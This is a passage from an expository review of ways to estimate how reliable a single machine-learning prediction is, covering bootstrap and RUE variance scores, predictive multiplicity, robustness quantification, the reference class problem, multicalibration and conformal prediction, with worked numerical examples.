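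The ideas behind these two measures predate Shahbazi and Asudeh's work. *Estimating Pointwise Reliability of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Context* (Correia, 2025) reviews earlier scores based on distance, clusters and the spread of neighbours' outcomes, including CONFIVE from 2012. Shahbazi and Asudeh believe they were the first to propose data-centric measures of this kind. Their contribution is to put both checks on a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them in a single warning that does not use the prediction.

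In three studies with health data, Correia compared methods that combine density with local fit to methods that use only one of the two. Among the predictions each method rated as highly reliable, the combined methods generally had lower error rates. This supports combining different kinds of evidence, but Correia did not test the strong and weak measures. In the two classification studies, the combined method also uses the model's predictions for the query and its neighbours, which Shahbazi and Asudeh's scores do not use.

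## How much the prediction depends on the particular training data

A prediction also depends on which cases happened to be in the training set. Another hospital, or the same one a year later, would have recorded different patients, and a model trained on them might give a different answer. A prediction is stable if such changes in the data would leave it about the same.

### Stability and correctness

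A stable prediction can still be wrong, as when a model answers "will repay" for every loan applicant. A user can learn more from instability. Suppose developers train 100 models on different samples, and for one query 70 answer yes and 30 answer no. Either the 30 or the 70 are wrong, so at least 30% of the models are wrong about this query. If the models split evenly, exactly half are wrong. If they all agree, they may all be right or all be wrong.

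Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, use a standard formula that leads to the same conclusion for quantities. Averaged over possible training sets,

expected squared distance from the best possible prediction = variance + bias²

The variance is the scatter of the models' predictions around their average, and the bias is the gap between that average and the best possible prediction. Developers can estimate the variance from their data, but they can't calculate the bias because nobody knows the best possible prediction. A stability score estimates only the variance, so it gives a minimum for the expected error but no maximum.

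### The bootstrap

Developers rarely have 100 independent training sets, but the bootstrap, a classic statistical method, imitates them by resampling a single training set. As in a random forest, a program draws n cases at random, with replacement, from the n training cases. It trains a new model on this resample and repeats the process, typically 50 to 200 times. The standard deviation of the resulting predictions for a query measures how unstable the prediction is.

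Suppose the model y = θx, whose only parameter is the slope θ, is fitted by least squares to three training cases with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and outcomes 2.1, 3.8 and 6.1. The fitted slope is 2, and the residuals (outcomes minus predictions) are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1. A resample of three cases, drawn with replacement, might contain the first case once and the second twice, which gives a slope of 17.3/9 ≈ 1.92. Across all 27 equally likely ordered draws, the slope has a standard deviation of 0.045, so the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.09 at x = 2 and 0.45 at x = 10.

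Training 100 large networks is expensive, and someone who audits a finished model may not be able to retrain it at all.

### Imitating the bootstrap without retraining

Schulam and Saria replace the retraining with a calculation they call resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE). It uses the gradient of the trained model's loss on each training case, which shows how that loss would change if the parameters moved slightly. It also uses the model's Hessian H, a table of second derivatives that shows how sharply the total loss curves as the parameters move.

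Drawing a resample amounts to giving each training case a weight equal to the number of times it appears. In ordinary training every weight is 1. If the weights change a little, the parameters that minimise the loss move from θ̂ to approximately

θ* ≈ θ̂ − H⁻¹ Σ (wᵢ − 1) gᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of case i and gᵢ is the gradient of its loss. The program draws many sets of weights, calculates θ* for each, and makes a prediction with each θ*. The standard deviation of these predictions is the score.

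In the example, with half the squared error as the loss, the three gradients are −0.1, 0.4 and −0.3, and the Hessian is 1² + 2² + 3² = 14. For the resample with weights 1, 2 and 0, the approximate slope is 2 − (0.4 + 0.3)/14 = 1.95, while retraining gives 1.92.

#### Why the score combines density and local fit

The variance of these predictions has a simple approximate form. A small change in the parameters changes the prediction at x by roughly that change multiplied by ∇f(x), the gradient of the prediction. For a squared-error loss, the loss gradient of a training case is its residual rᵢ times ∇f(xᵢ), apart from the sign. In a large training set, the weights have a variance close to 1 and are almost independent, so the contributions of the cases add up:

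variance at x ≈ Σ rᵢ² k(x, xᵢ), where k(x, xᵢ) = [∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(xᵢ)]²

The factor k measures how similar two cases are in terms of the model's parameters. Two cases are similar if parameter changes that move the prediction for one also tend to move the prediction for the other, even if their inputs are far apart.

In the example, ∇f(x) is simply x, so k(x, xᵢ) = (x·xᵢ/14)² and

variance at x ≈ x² (0.1² × 1² + 0.2² × 2² + 0.1² × 3²)/14² = 0.26x²/196

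The approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.07 at x = 2 and 0.36 at x = 10. The full bootstrap gave 0.09 and 0.45, so the approximation is about a fifth too low here. It should be more accurate with more training cases, because a typical resample then changes the parameters less.

The squared residuals provide the local fit test, since large errors on similar training cases raise the score. The Hessian provides a form of density test. Schulam and Saria treat curvature as a stand-in for density, because many relevant cases together make the loss rise steeply when the parameters move. If each of the three cases appeared ten times, for example, the Hessian would be 140 and the standard deviation at x = 2 would fall from 0.07 to 0.02.

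The form of the model limits this density test. Every line through the origin predicts 0 at x = 0, so the score there is 0 even if the true outcome is 5 and no training case is nearby.

RUE also relies on training residuals, so it has the same problem with training errors as CONFINE. If a large network fits every training label exactly, RUE gives every query a score of 0, even though actually retraining the network on resamples would change many predictions.

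Large models also make the Hessian hard to handle. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so the Hessian of a network with a million parameters has a trillion entries. It may also have no inverse, in which case Schulam and Saria add a constant to its diagonal.

### RUE on eight data sets

Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight standard data sets with numerical outcomes, such as house prices, concrete strength and power plant output. They split each data set 20 times and trained a network with 50 hidden units on each split. For the larger data sets they used only about 600 training cases, because they expected the scores to be most useful when data are scarce.

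RUE was compared with three other scores that work on a finished model. The first is a kernel density estimate of the inputs. The second, the Laplace approximation, uses the Hessian but not the residuals, so it tests density but not local fit. The third, Bootstrap SGD, takes one small training step on each resample and needs no Hessian.

RUE had the highest AUROC for most data sets and error tolerances. It separated large errors from small ones well on the energy data about building efficiency. On the power plant data, every score had an AUROC below 0.56, barely better than chance.

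In a second test, they turned each prediction into a bell curve whose variance was the squared score plus an estimate of the noise in the outcomes, which was the same for every query. They measured how well the curves fitted the true outcomes by the average negative log likelihood, where lower is better. They compared the results with those of deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points.

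| Data set | RUE | Laplace | Bootstrap SGD | Deep ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 2.54 | 4.12 | 2.55 | 2.39 |
| Concrete | 3.36 | 4.09 | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Energy | 2.27 | 3.66 | 2.32 | 1.40 |
| Robot arm | −0.34 | 0.11 | −0.32 | −1.19 |
| Ship propulsion | −3.33 | −2.74 | −3.01 | −4.17 |
| Power plant | 2.88 | 4.51 | 2.90 | 2.78 |
| Wine quality | 1.01 | 1.47 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Yachts | 3.02 | 3.88 | 2.99 | 1.18 |

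RUE beat the Laplace approximation everywhere, which suggests the residuals matter. Its lead over a single training step was usually tiny, so the Hessian contributed less than the theory might lead one to expect. Deep ensembles did best on all eight data sets, but their figures come from an earlier paper that used different models and training procedures.

For the power plant, RUE's likelihood is close to that of deep ensembles even though its AUROC is near chance. The noise estimate, which is the same for every query, must account for most of that fit. A good likelihood is therefore weak evidence that a score can identify which predictions are wrong.

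### The infinitesimal jackknife

RUE's variance formula is closely related to the infinitesimal jackknife, a method from 1972. The ordinary jackknife leaves out one training case at a time and records how far the prediction moves. The infinitesimal version gives case i slightly more weight and calculates Uᵢ, the rate at which the prediction changes. The estimated variance is (1/n²) Σ Uᵢ². For a model fitted by minimising an average loss, this equals the same sum of squared residuals weighted by similarity, so in the example it also gives 0.07 and 0.36.

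*The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (Ghosal, Zhou and Hooker, 2022; published in Statistical Science, 2026) extends the infinitesimal jackknife to the difference between two models' predictions and to models built by combining others. For a random forest, the method needs no gradients. Each tree trains on a random sample of the data, so a program can estimate a case's influence from how the trees' predictions vary with the number of times the case appears in their samples. If trees with two copies of a patient's record predict a much higher risk than trees without it, that patient has a large influence on the prediction.

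With too few trees, random differences between them inflate the variance estimate. In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues found that a common correction made the intervals too narrow, while an alternative gave 95% intervals that contained the model's average prediction about 95% of the time or more. They also define a separate check for whether the intervals contain the true average outcome. A biased model's intervals can fail that check even if the variance estimate is accurate.

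The method still worked for ensembles of XGBoost models, a popular kind of boosted decision trees, but it "rapidly breaks down" for small neural networks. This does not necessarily contradict RUE's results on networks. Ghosal and colleagues wanted the formula to give a correct variance, whereas RUE uses it to rank predictions, and a score can rank predictions usefully even if its scale is wrong.

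#### Separating noisy labels from missing data

Nodet and George adapt these estimates to larger networks by approximating the Hessian one layer at a time, and they compare two versions. The "Ho" version uses the average squared residual for every case, so it doesn't account for some regions being noisier than others. The "HeC3" version divides each case's own residual by one minus its leverage, which approximates the error the model would have made without that case. In the three-case example, this division enlarges the residuals to 0.11, −0.28 and 0.28. The standard deviation is then 0.15 at x = 2 and 0.73 at x = 10, about twice RUE's values, because each case strongly affects the fit when there are only three.

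To test the two versions, they grouped images of handwritten digits into two artificial classes. They gave one digit random labels and removed another from the training set. The ratio of HeC3 to Ho identified test images of the randomly labelled digit with an AUROC of 0.97, and 0.99 in the same test on images of clothing. Images of the missing digit were harder to identify, with an AUROC of about 0.80 for either version and 0.7 in the clothing test. A high HeC3 score with a low Ho score is therefore a reason to clean the labels. If both are high, collecting more data is a better choice.

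On the CIFAR-10 photographs, HeC3 detected the errors of one network with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.88 for an ensemble of ten networks. For a second type of network, the figures were 0.75 and 0.80. HeC3 took minutes to compute and the ensemble took hours to train, so the time saved may justify the small loss of accuracy.

#### Which training cases cause the instability

*Ribbon* (2026), a related method, imitates the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the training cases random fractional weights instead of whole-number counts. It also shifts the parameters of one trained model instead of retraining it.

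Each term of the variance comes from a single training case, so the terms show which cases make a prediction unstable. In the example, the case at x = 2 accounts for 0.16 of the total 0.26, or 62%. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proposes using such influences for "uncertainty attribution" and demonstrates the idea with 100 approximated models of handwritten digits. Someone could then check the most influential cases for mistakes before relying on the prediction.

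### Adding the query with an invented label

In *Estimation of individual prediction reliability using the local sensitivity analysis*, Bosnić and Kononenko (2008) add the query itself to the training set instead of resampling. They label it slightly above the model's original prediction, retrain the model, and record its new prediction. They then do the same with a label below the original prediction, and repeat this for shifts of different sizes. The SAvar score measures the spread of the new predictions, and SAbias measures whether they move further in one direction than the other.

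In the three-case example, the model predicts 4 at x = 2. Adding the query to the training data with a label of 5 raises the prediction to 4.22, and a label of 3 lowers it to 3.78. At x = 10, the original prediction is 20, and labels of 21 and 19 move it to 20.88 and 19.12. The invented label shifts the prediction about four times as much at x = 10, where the three real cases constrain the line only weakly.

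For least squares, how far the prediction moves depends on the query's leverage and not on the residuals, so SAvar tests only data density. SAbias is always zero, because shifting the label up or down by the same amount moves the prediction equally far in opposite directions. A decision tree can behave differently, since a new label may change where the tree splits.

Bosnić and Kononenko (2010), in *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions*, tested nine reliability scores on 28 data sets with eight kinds of model. They counted a score as successful if it had a statistically significant positive correlation with the prediction error. SAvar succeeded on 54% of the data sets with linear regression. The signed version of SAbias succeeded on 82% with regression trees, but its absolute value had the lowest average success of the nine scores. Using cross-validation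 to choose a score for each data set and model raised the success rate to 73% on 15 of the data sets.

The criterion is lenient. With 200 cases, a correlation of 0.14 is significant, although a score with that correlation would be little help in estimating a single error. The method is also slow, because five sizes of shift require ten retrainings for every query.

### When equally good models disagree

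Several models can fit the same training data about equally well and still disagree about individuals. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) studies this problem, called predictive multiplicity. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) says a prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if some model has an error rate within a small margin of the best model's but predicts at least one case differently from the best model.

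Two common measures are discrepancy and ambiguity. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if developers replaced the best model with one competing model. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model gives a different prediction from the best model. Suppose there are 100 applicants and three competing models, each of which changes the decision for five applicants, with no overlap between the three groups. The discrepancy is 5% and the ambiguity is 15%.

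High accuracy limits discrepancy. If two models are each 95% accurate on a yes-or-no question, their predictions can differ in at most 10% of cases. Ambiguity can be much higher, because each competing model may change the prediction for different cases.

Models can also make the same yes-or-no prediction for every case but give different risk estimates. In an artificial example in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), two such models put one case's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. A doctor who treats patients above a risk of 20% would make opposite decisions about that case depending on the model.

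#### Arbitrary predictions about reoffending

Research on multiplicity usually compares models trained on the same data. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead varied the data, training 100 logistic regression models on resamples of COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. All 100 models predicted that one person would reoffend. They split about evenly on another, so that person's prediction depended on which resample the model was trained on.

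They define self-consistency as the probability that two models trained on different samples agree about a case. With B models, of which B₀ predict "no" and B₁ predict "yes", the estimate is

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1))

If 90 of 101 models predict "yes" and 11 predict "no", self-consistency is 1 − 1,980/10,100 = 0.80. A 51 to 50 split gives 0.495, which is practically the minimum.

About half of the COMPAS test cases had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at least 19 of the 101 random forests disagreed with the majority. Nearly a quarter had a self-consistency close to 0.5, so about half of the forests must be wrong about each of those people, whatever that person went on to do. A forest already averages many trees trained on resamples, but this was evidently not enough to make its predictions stable.

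On an income data set, most cases had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions for men were less consistent than those for women. An average over all cases would hide this difference. Cooper and colleagues propose averaging many models and giving no answer when self-consistency is low. This also improves accuracy on the remaining cases.

### How far the learned distribution can change

The bootstrap estimates how much a prediction is likely to vary. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, instead ask how much the model would have to change before it made a different prediction. This avoids estimating how wrong the model is, which is difficult with little data or when new cases come from a different population.

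Their method applies to generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability p(c, f) for every combination of a class c and a set of input values f. The model predicts the class with the highest joint probability. To alter the distribution, they keep a share 1 − ε of it and replace the remaining share ε with any distribution at all. The global robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε that can change it:

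ε = Δ/(1 + Δ)

where Δ is the joint probability of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up. Suppose the joint probabilities for a patient's record are 0.03 for "healthy" and 0.01 for "ill". Then Δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.0196, so replacing about 2% of the distribution is enough to change the prediction.

For a rarer record, the joint probabilities might be 0.0003 and 0.0001. The model's confidence is still 75%, but ε is only 0.0002. Δ equals the probability of the record multiplied by the gap between the two classes' conditional probabilities, so global robustness combines the model's confidence with a kind of density test. It can underestimate the reliability of predictions for records that are rare but easy to classify.

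A second measure, local robustness, keeps the structure of the model. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the probability of a class by the probability of each input value given that class. Local robustness is the smallest share ε that changes the prediction when it is replaced in each of these distributions separately. Suppose two classes are equally likely, and the observed values of two inputs have probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 in the predicted class but 0.2 and 0.4 in the other. The smallest share is then 0.21.

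#### Robustness against uncertainty

Detavernier and De Bock first used artificial data with three classes and four inputs. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 cases and varied how much the training population differed from the test population. When there was enough data and the populations were the same, robustness ranked predictions as well as the usual uncertainty measures did. As the training sets shrank and the populations grew further apart, the uncertainty measures became much worse at ranking predictions, while robustness still ranked them well in all but the most extreme setting.

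On real data, the advantage is smaller. In *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025), Detavernier and De Bock found no clear winner on 14 data sets. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), they compared the two robustness measures with six uncertainty measures, again on 14 data sets. Some of the six use the model's own probabilities, and others use ten models trained on bootstrap resamples. They also tested generative forests, which are related to random forests. For the shifted setting, they used only 50 training cases and gave each input value a 0.2 probability of being replaced by a wrong one.

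The table gives the accuracy of the accepted predictions, averaged over all acceptance rates and then over the 14 data sets. The last column shows the uncertainty measure with the highest average in each setting.

| Setting | Local robustness ranked first | Local robustness | Global robustness | Best uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, standard | 6 of 14 | 0.887 | 0.833 | 0.896 |
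| Generative forests, standard | 7 of 14 | 0.896 | 0.861 | 0.886 |
| Naive Bayes, few cases and shift | 9 of 14 | 0.842 | 0.801 | 0.834 |

In the standard setting with naive Bayes, local robustness ranked first more often than any other measure but had a slightly lower average, because it did badly on a few data sets. With few cases and a shift, it also had the higher average, but by less than one percentage point. These results support local robustness as a useful alternative when the training data are poor, but not as a general replacement. Global robustness did badly on some data sets. On one with 22 inputs from heart scans, it scored 0.574 with naive Bayes, against 0.951 for the best uncertainty measure.

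Detavernier and De Bock also combined the two approaches by taking a weighted average of each prediction's positions in the two rankings, with the weight chosen on the training data. For naive Bayes, combining global robustness with uncertainty beat both measures used alone on eight of the 14 data sets, usually by a small margin, so even a weak measure can apparently add information. For generative forests, the combination often used only one ranking, and sometimes it was the worse one.

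Both robustness measures need a generative classifier, and these experiments used only inputs with a finite set of values. Detavernier and De Bock hope to extend local robustness to more complex models, including those that classify images.

### Errors that every resample shares

Resampling can't correct a mistake that runs through the whole training set. If a hospital recorded every mild case of a disease as healthy, every resample will contain the same wrong labels, and the models will agree on the wrong answer. Resampling also can't make up for a region with no training cases. In Young's example, the query is in region B but every training case comes from region A, so every case in every resample does too.

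Ensembles that vary only the random starting point share even more, because all their members train on the same cases. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) tested this on a particle physics reconstruction problem, using simulated data with a known true answer. An ensemble of networks trained on a single version of the noisy data underestimated the uncertainty because it left out the variation that new measurements would add.

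Robustness quantification covers changes that resampling the training data can't produce, because it allows part of the distribution to be replaced with any other distribution. It measures how much the distribution must change to alter a prediction, but it can't show whether the real population differs from the training population by that much. If the labels were systematically wrong, a robust prediction may be wrong too, and it would take a large correction to the training distribution to change it.

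Bootstrap scores can miss uncertainty about a feature that never varied in training. Suppose a linear model predicts recovery time partly from whether a patient takes a certain drug, but none of the training patients took it. With the usual penalty on large coefficients, the drug's coefficient is zero in the original model and in every resample. A patient who takes the drug therefore gets the same prediction and bootstrap score as an otherwise identical patient who does not. RUE also misses the difference, because no training case has a gradient in that direction. The Laplace approximation can flag the patient because the training data do not constrain the drug's coefficient. Checking whether each input lies within its training range can also flag the patient.

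## What can be guaranteed about a single case

Most of the scores described so far rank predictions but don't give the probability that any one of them is right. A user may want a firmer statement, such as that this prediction has a 90% chance of being correct, or that a given range has a 90% chance of containing the true outcome. Both probabilities depend on which other cases count as comparable.

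### The reference class problem

Suppose a bank's model predicts that an applicant will repay a loan. The applicant is 26 and self-employed. On held-out cases, the model is right about 97% of applicants under 30 and 80% of self-employed applicants. Only three held-out applicants are both, and the model is right about two of them. The chance that this prediction is right is therefore 97%, 80% or 67%, depending on which group the applicant is placed in.

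Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949, and it is now called the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it arises in some form for every major interpretation of probability. Applied to the reliability of a prediction, the argument runs as follows:

1. A single prediction is right or wrong once, so people can measure a success rate only in a group.
2. The query belongs to many groups with different success rates.
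3. Nothing in the data makes one of these groups the correct one.
4. The data therefore do not determine a single probability that this prediction is right.

The local fit test is open to the same objection. It uses the query's neighbourhood as the reference class, so its result depends on the choice of distance and k.

#### Using everything known about the case

One reply is that the correct group is the one that matches the query on everything known. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers this reply using the example of Sam, whose life insurer wants to know his risk of dying within a year. As the description of Sam gets more detailed, fewer people match it, until only Sam is left. The death rate among the people who match might settle at a stable value before that point, which Dawid calls "deep" risk, but there is little evidence that it does. Even a coin toss might have a probability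 of 0 or 1 for someone who knew enough about the thumb, the coin and the air.

Larger groups don't remove the ambiguity either. In another of Dawid's examples, a student called Karl is about to take a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his failure rate in other exams or from other students' failure rate in this one. The two estimates may differ even with plenty of data, because the first reflects Karl's ability and the second reflects the difficulty of the exam.

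#### Starting from individual forecasts

In another reply, a forecaster first assigns a probability to every case by any method, and others then check these forecasts against the rates in groups. Suppose it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. A forecaster who always says 50% is right on average over all days, but fails when someone checks only the odd days. Dawid extends such checks to every group that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days.

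Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass all these checks, their forecasts must become practically identical in the long run. The theorem does not determine the probability for any particular case, because the forecasters could change any finite number of their forecasts and still pass. No procedure is guaranteed to pass for every possible sequence of weather. The forecasts also depend on the information used, so a forecaster who also knows the wind speed will give different forecasts.

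### Making rival forecasts agree

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, adapts these checks to finite data. It requires forecasts to match the observed rates in every group on a chosen list, including among the cases in a group that receive the same forecast. It can also be applied to reliability scores, because a prediction is either right or wrong.

Two multicalibrated scores can differ for the same prediction. Suppose the list contains only two groups, applicants under 40 and applicants of 40 or over. In each group, half the applicants are self-employed, and the model is right for 70% of the self-employed and 90% of the rest. Score A gives every prediction an 80% chance of being right. Score B gives 70% for the self-employed and 90% for everyone else. Both scores match the observed rates in both age groups, but they differ by 10 percentage points for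 every applicant.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how to use such a disagreement. The cases where A is higher than B are the self-employed applicants, for whom A predicts a rate of 80% and B predicts 70%. Checking a few thousand of them is enough to show that A is wrong, and lowering A by 10 points for this group corrects it. The cases where A is lower than B then show the opposite mistake.

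The general argument is short. Suppose two models' forecasts differ by more than ε on a share α of all cases. One of the models must be higher on at least half of those cases. In that group the two average forecasts differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 away from the true rate. Shifting that model's forecasts to match the true rate reduces its mean squared error by at least

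(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

If the models differ by more than 0.2 on 10% of cases, each correction reduces one model's error by at least 0.0005. Errors cannot fall below zero, so if both models start with an error of 0.2, they must agree to within 0.2 on more than 90% of cases after at most 800 corrections. The group rates can only be estimated from real data, but Roth and colleagues prove that a moderate sample is enough. Its size does not depend on the complexity of the models or the number of inputs per case.

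Equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person. Roth and colleagues attribute this to the usual practice of choosing among models of one kind, such as linear models. If two such models are equally accurate but disagree about many people, using one to correct the other produces a more accurate model, though it may no longer be linear.

#### Agreement without truth

Roth and colleagues guarantee that forecasters will agree, but not that their forecasts will be correct. They compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God chose the rainy days at random before time began. No one could tell the two worlds apart from records of past weather. Two forecasters who both say 50% would agree and would have no reason in their data to change their forecasts, even though in the second world the correct forecast for each day is either 0% or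 100%.

They also discuss the objection that two models may agree on 99% of people and still disagree about a man called Kasey, who isn't helped by their agreement about others. They reply that such cases are rare enough for an institution to send them to a panel of experts or use the forecast that favours the person. This seems a sensible policy, but it concedes that Kasey's own probability remains unsettled. The 99% also refers to the population from which the data came. If the sampling missed most people like Kasey, there may be many more of them than that figure suggests.

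Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, separate the problem of finding the probability for a single individual from that of making forecasts for many individuals at once without large conflicts between the forecasts. Statistical tools cannot solve the first problem, but having many cases helps with the second.

Others doubt that calibration answers the original question, or that the question needs an answer. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that anyone who could identify the right group for each person could look up that group's rate, and would not need calibration within groups. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) separates the question of whether each event has one true probability from that of which group to choose. It treats probabilities as something people construct, and concludes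 that the reference class problem is not really a problem. If so, the bank's case has no true probability, but the bank still has to decide whether to act on 97% or 80%.

Dawid also denies that objective individual risks exist, and recommends judging forecasters by their record on many cases. Forecasts that use detailed information about a person could be sharper than those based on a few characteristics, but their accuracy is harder to check. The choice of k involves the same compromise.

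### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids assigning a probability to one prediction. It produces a prediction set, which is a range of values or a list of classes, and guarantees how often such sets contain the true outcome. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works like this for a quantity such as a house price:

1. Fit the model to one part of the labelled data and keep another part, say 99 cases, for calibration.
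2. Calculate the absolute error of the model's prediction for each calibration case.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest.
4. For a new case, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

If the 90th smallest error is €12,000 and the model predicts €300,000 for a new house, the range is €288,000 to €312,000.

The 90th smallest of the 99 calibration errors is used because the new case makes 100 cases in all. If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of having a rank of 90 or lower, which is equivalent to being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. In general, the rank to use is the number of calibration cases plus one, multiplied by the target coverage and rounded up, and ties can only increase coverage.

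This reasoning assumes nothing about the shape of the data or the quality of the model. A bad model has large calibration errors, so its ranges are wide. The rule needs enough calibration cases to give a finite range, which means at least 19 for a target of 95%. With 19 cases, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, the largest error. With 18 cases, the rank is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th error, so the range has to be infinite.

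#### What the 90% is an average of

The 90% coverage is an average over both calibration samples and new cases. With 99 calibration cases, the rule's true coverage varies between calibration samples with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

The averaging over new cases matters more for a single query. Suppose the ranges contain the true outcome in 94% of cases for nine tenths of the population, but in only 54% for the remaining tenth, the difficult cases. Overall coverage is then 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.90, as guaranteed. If every range has the same width and the errors follow bell curves centred on zero, this happens when errors in the difficult cases are about two and a half times as large as in the others. A user with a difficult case has only a 54% chance that the range contains the true outcome.

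A better measure of error can help. Dividing each calibration error by an estimate of its size, as in the method for missing benchmark results, makes the ranges wider where the model does badly. But the guarantee still holds only on average across cases, however well the widths match the difficulty of each one.

### Why no method can promise coverage at every point

Ideally, a range would have 90% coverage for each possible query, whatever the population. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (Vovk, 2024) uses an example to explain why this requirement is too strong. In 999 training cases, all with different inputs, the outcome always equals the input. If the query comes from the same population, its outcome probably equals its input too. An exception would be the only one among 1,000 cases, so conformal prediction can give the single value y = x at any confidence level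 below 99.9%.

That argument treats the query as a random draw like the others. The statistician R. A. Fisher recommended treating the observed inputs as fixed, since only they seem relevant to the current case. But then each input can have its own distribution of outcomes, and no training case has the same input as the query. Without an assumption connecting one input to another, the training data don't limit what the query's outcome could be.

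Vovk notes that Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved the stronger result that useful prediction sets are impossible even if only the query's input is fixed, unless that exact input has a positive probability of occurring. The following sketch shows why.

Suppose a method achieves 90% coverage at every point of every population with 1,000 training cases. In one population, a house's neighbours in the input space all cost about €300,000. A second population differs only in a tiny region around this house, which contains one case in a million and where every price is €1 billion. The chance that the training data include a case from that region is less than 0.1%, so the two populations almost always produce indistinguishable training data. The predicted range for this house must include €1 billion at least 90% of the time in the second population, and therefore at least 89.9% of the time in the first.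 The same argument applies to any other price, so the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average. For a classifier, each possible class would have to be in the predicted set about 90% of the time.

Barber and colleagues (2021) studied the weaker requirement of 90% coverage in every group above a certain size, without naming the groups in advance. Vovk points out that this can be achieved, but only trivially, by using ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target. If the prediction sets miss 1% of all cases, a group that makes up 10% of the population can have at most 10% misses, even if it contains every miss. A target of 99% is enough for groups of that size, but with 99 calibration cases it means using the largest calibration error for every prediction. Protecting groups that make up 1% of the population takes a target of 99.9% and at least 999 calibration cases.

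### What each way out gives up

The impossibility result applies only when coverage must hold at every point and in every population, the data are limited, the sets must be informative, and exact inputs almost never repeat. When inputs do repeat, as with the 100 identical patients, developers can measure the rate among matching cases. When they don't, each alternative relaxes at least one of the other conditions.

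| Approach | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration by group | 90% coverage in each group chosen in advance | Coverage at every point |
| Local weighting | 90% on average, and approximately 90% locally under further assumptions | Coverage at every point in every population |
| Shift classes | 90% under every change in the mix of cases from a chosen family | Coverage at every point |
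| Large-sample methods | Coverage near 90% at each point as the data grow, in well-behaved populations | A guarantee with limited data |
| An assumed model | 90% at the query itself if the model is correct | Validity in every population |
| Very large sets | High coverage everywhere | Informative sets |

Leverage relies on an assumed model, in which the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it is normally distributed. If those assumptions hold, it gives a range with the right coverage at the query itself, even far from the training data. No method in this field comes closer to a guarantee for a single case, but the guarantee fails if the true relationship is curved.

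#### Separate groups

Calibration by group applies the conformal rule separately to each group. In the example with 94% and 54% coverage, it would narrow the ranges for the easy cases and widen them for the difficult ones until both groups had 90% coverage. But this requires knowing in advance which cases are difficult, and each group needs its own calibration cases.

The reference class problem arises again here. Calibrating on applicants under 30 gives one set for the 26-year-old applicant, and calibrating on the self-employed gives another. Reporting every outcome in either set keeps coverage at 90% or more in both groups but makes the answer less precise. It still doesn't guarantee any level of coverage for applicants who are both self-employed and under 30.

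#### Weights around the query

Leying Guan's localized conformal prediction (2023) gives more weight to errors on calibration cases close to the query, much as CONFINE uses the errors on the nearest cases. It then adjusts the confidence level to preserve the guarantee of average coverage. Its ranges can be narrower where nearby errors are smaller.

If hardly any calibration case is close to the query, the range can become infinite, which is useful because it acts as a built-in density test. But the guarantee for all populations still holds only on average. Good coverage near a particular query requires the errors to change gradually from one place to the next, and the region in the sketch above where prices jump to €1 billion breaks that assumption.

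#### Changes in the mix of cases

In *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès describe a change in the population as a set of weights on the cases. For example, doubling the weight of self-employed applicants represents a bank that attracts more of them. The user chooses a family of such changes, and the prediction sets keep their coverage under every change in that family.

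A family that includes the weight for each group guarantees coverage within every group, even when the groups overlap. A family can also include weights that vary gradually, such as one that rises with age. Guaranteeing coverage for one exact query would require a family that could put all the weight on that query, and doing so for every query at once is the same impossible requirement as before. For very flexible families, Gibbs and colleagues therefore accept some error in the coverage and estimate its size.

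### A remote query without a warning

Shahbazi and Asudeh compared conformal prediction with their weak measure on artificial data with three classes, using the naive Bayes classifier's probabilities as the conformal score. For a query far from the training data, the conformal set contained only the predicted class at coverage targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, while the weak measure flagged the query.

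Conformal prediction does not guarantee a warning for a rare query, because its coverage is an average that such a query hardly affects. If the query comes from a different population, even the average guarantee no longer applies. Shahbazi and Asudeh acknowledge that researchers in conformal prediction already recognise the lack of guarantees in poorly represented regions.

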